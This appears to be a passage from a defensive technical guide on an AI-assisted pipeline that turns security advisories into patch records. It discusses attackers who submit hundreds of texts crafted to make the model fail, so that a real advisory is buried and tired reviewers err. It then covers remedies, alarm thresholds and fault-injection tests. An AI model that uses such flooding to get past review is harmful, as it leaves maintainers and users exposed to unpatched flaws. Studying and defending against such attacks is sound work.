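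If an outsider submits 300 texts designed to fail, reviewing them takes another 50 hours at ten minutes each. Generating them would cost about nine cents at the price Przymus and colleagues paid for malicious bug reports. An engineer who spends four hours a day on items that have exhausted their retries can review 24. Ten ordinary items arrive each day, leaving time for 14 of the 300, so clearing the backlog takes more than four working weeks.

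Large bursts also happen without an attacker. In *Daniel's week*, a message to the mailing list for the data-transfer tool curl, lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) wrote that the project received 18 security reports within 24 hours in May 2026. Two years earlier, that many took two months to arrive. Most such reports now have some value. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that 15% to 16% are real vulnerabilities and many of the rest identify ordinary bugs. A team therefore can't discard a sudden burst of reports unread.

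### What an attacker gains from forced failures

The attacker's first gain is delay, since someone who has made the real acme-yaml advisory fail can bury it under 300 others. The damage depends on which item has to wait. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the curl project brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw. The other 21 flaws fixed in that release were less serious, and a team that read reports strictly in order might have reached the serious one last.

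The attacker's second gain is that a tired reviewer may mistakenly copy 2.3.1 from the advisory into the record by hand. The validator can miss this error for the same reasons it can miss the model's.

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, call the use of fake attacks to hide a real one "informational denial of service". In their simulations, making some categories of alert less noticeable cut the risk by up to 20%, but the operators were mathematical models, not people. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, describe "prevalence denial" attacks, which flood analysts with harmless signals until they pay less attention.

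### How much does a flood tire reviewers?

The experimental evidence is limited. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people recruited at a university judged simulated alarms about suspicious logins. One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false.

The second group took 40% longer. Of the alarms a typical member passed on as real, only 33% were, compared with 80% in the first group. Most of this drop comes from the second group having fewer real alarms to find. If it had made mistakes at the first group's average rates, about 31% of the alarms it passed on would have been real. The extra time is therefore the clearer effect. Both groups got about three-quarters of all alarms right, and they did not differ significantly in the share of real alarms they caught.

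Everyone finished within an hour, so the experiment can't show the effects of weeks of false alarms. Guidetti and colleagues report that trained analysts can start getting worse at spotting threats in under 20 minutes. That finding comes from a laboratory study of 20 people in 40-minute trials, and Guidetti and colleagues consider the task much simpler than real network defense.

Evidence from working security teams is mostly descriptive. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a review of 119 publications, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe analysts coping with overload by silencing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on a tool's severity score. The last two habits are dangerous with advisories, because the attacker may have supplied the severity. The maintainers of curl also report personal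 strain. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg: "I work more than I've done before, but the flood keeps coming."

At one large site that Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Advisories that exhaust their retries are normally much more worth reading than those alerts, because most should describe real flaws. A flood of 300 removes that advantage, because the ten ordinary items then make up only 3% of what a reviewer sees.

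More review can also mean more missed threats. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) modeled a team whose analysts recognize 90% of real attacks. When the analysts reviewed every alert instead of 12% of them, false alarms fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%. These results depend on the assumed 90%, but a reviewer who wrongly dismisses an advisory still leaves the flaw in place. Closing an item should therefore require a completed record or a reason from a fixed list.

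### Which remedies hold up?

Suppose the 300 hostile texts arrive overnight, followed by the real acme-yaml advisory, which also fails on every retry. The engineer reads 24 items a day, in order of arrival unless a remedy changes the order.

| Remedy | When the engineer reads the real advisory | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 13 | No need |
| Limit of five items a day per source | Day 1 | Use 300 accounts |
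| Separate queue for maintainers' advisories | Day 1 | Take over a maintainer's account |
| Known exploitation first | Day 1 if the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, otherwise day 13 | Act before the catalog lists the flaw |
| One-day deadline | Uncertain; the controller raises it again on day 2, with more than 270 others | Send more texts |

Separate queues work best here, provided the team reserves time for each one every day. A flood of strangers' reports then can't delay the maintainers' own advisories.

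Limits per source are weak on their own. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), people the curl project banned for submitting poor AI-written reports could return the next day with new accounts. All unfamiliar sources should therefore share one daily allowance of review time. Anything over the allowance stays in the queue. This is unfair to honest strangers, but a real flaw will often also reach the team through the maintainers or the CVE list.

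Priority has to come from signals the submitter can't control. Before curl ended its reward program in January 2026, a critical flaw could earn up to $10,000, and Stenberg told Brockmeier's audience, "that's why every report is labeled critical." During a flood of reports, a high rating should therefore count only if it comes from a trusted source. Known exploitation is the strongest trusted signal but arrives late, so a flaw's absence from the catalog doesn't make it safe to ignore. A new acme-yaml release in the package registry comes earlier, and outsiders normally can't publish one.

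Deadlines keep items from being forgotten, but reviewers still need time to read them. In Jing's design, a request for approval that nobody answers is refused after a fixed time. Automatic refusal is safe for a command, but an unread advisory should go to a second person instead. To avoid sending 300 separate reminders, the controller can send one summary with counts by source and package, plus separate alerts for maintainers' advisories and known exploited flaws.

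The curl project tried a more drastic remedy and accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers felt immediate relief and that no emergency arose. The rules for CVE Numbering Authorities require a response within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but no case that month tested this rule. Stenberg also expected a backlog on reopening and didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. A patching team has less freedom to pause, because attackers can read a published advisory even if the team doesn't.

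### When should logged failures raise an alarm?

The log makes it possible to notice a hostile source before its texts fill the queue. Suppose 2% of items from ordinary sources end in exhaustion. A source that submits 40 items would then have 0.8 exhausted items on average. If failures are independent, the probability of four or more is:

P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − Σ C(40, i) × 0.02^i × 0.98^(40−i), summing over i = 0 to 3

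This comes to about 0.8%, so four exhausted items from one source are a good reason for a person to look.

But a team that watches many sources will see such coincidences regularly. The table assumes that every source is harmless and submits 40 items in the period:

| Alarm threshold | Probability for one source | Expected false alarms, 100 sources | Expected false alarms, 500 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
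| 4 exhausted items | 0.82% | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 exhausted items | 0.12% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 6 exhausted items | 0.014% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

A higher threshold avoids most false alarms but misses more attacks. If planted text raises a source's exhaustion rate to 10%, a threshold of four catches it 58% of the time and a threshold of six only 21%. With 500 sources, a threshold of five is a reasonable compromise.

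The baseline failure rate matters even more than the threshold. At the 5% rate used for the workload, a harmless source has a 14% chance of reaching four failures. The team should therefore calculate the baseline from its own log, preferably for each kind of source. False alarms will also be more frequent in practice than the table suggests, because failures cluster. For example, if maintainers write their advisories in an unusual format, many of those advisories may fail for the same harmless reason.

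An attacker with 300 accounts never triggers an alarm for any single source, so the controller also needs an alarm on the daily total. With 200 advisories a day and a 5% chance that each exhausts its retries, 20 or more should do so on about 0.3% of days, or roughly once a year. An alarm should lower the source's ceiling and alert a person. It shouldn't discard the source's items, because an attacker could then silence a maintainer by making their advisories fail.

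These counts are accurate only if the log is complete. In Jing's tests, two programs writing to the same log at once lost 9.7% of the entries, and eight lost 31.3%. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

### Testing the path before it is needed

Code that handles failures rarely runs in normal use, so the team has to cause failures to test it. Jing's benchmark has 32 such cases, including a missing policy file, an unwritable log and malformed requests. The system was designed to fail closed, but did so in only 28 of the 32 cases (87.5%).

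The acme-yaml tests should use a copy of the pipeline that replaces the acting component with a stand-in that only records what it receives. This guards against what happened in one of Jing's tests without a sandbox, when two attack commands reached the live system through a network share and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
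| Invalid record | Return 2.3.4 as the last affected version and 2.3.1 as the fix every time | Two attempts, then level 0 |
| Timeout | Delay every reply past the time limit | No action, and level 0 after an hour |
| Missing validator | Remove the schema, but return a correct record | One attempt, then level 0 |
| Unwritable log | Make the log read-only, but return a correct record | `process` stops, and the hourly job reports the item |
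| No fault | Return the correct record | The stand-in receives one upgrade to 2.3.5 |

The third and fourth tests need a correct record. An incorrect one would fail because of its own errors, so the test would pass without showing anything about the missing validator or the log.

The last row shows a different mistake. In Jing's system, an undefined variable made two kinds of request fail every time. Other code turned the error into a refusal, so the system looked stricter when part of it was broken.

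A test also has to confirm that the fault occurred. After a change to Jing's software, one of the injected faults silently stopped working, and the measured rate of failing closed dropped from 87.5% to 81.2% although the system was no less safe. The same could happen here if someone renames the schema file to inject a fault after the program has loaded the schema into memory.

Each of the first four tests can use the same short function:

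```python
def check_fault(fault, item):
    sent.clear()
    with inject(fault) as probe:
        try:
            process(item)
        except Exception:
            pass
        run_hourly_job(hours_later=2)
    assert probe.triggered
    assert sent == []
    assert person_notified(item)
```

The stand-in adds everything it receives to `sent`, which must stay empty. The last line checks that the item reached a person, because a pipeline that silently dropped every advisory would pass the other two checks.

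The team should run these tests after every change to the schema, the validator or the model version. A few times a year, it can also send the copy 300 invalid texts followed by one real advisory, and time how long the real one takes to reach the front of the queue. It can also test the reviewers by placing an advisory for an invented package in the live queue, with upgrades for that package disabled, and checking whether anyone reads it before the deadline.
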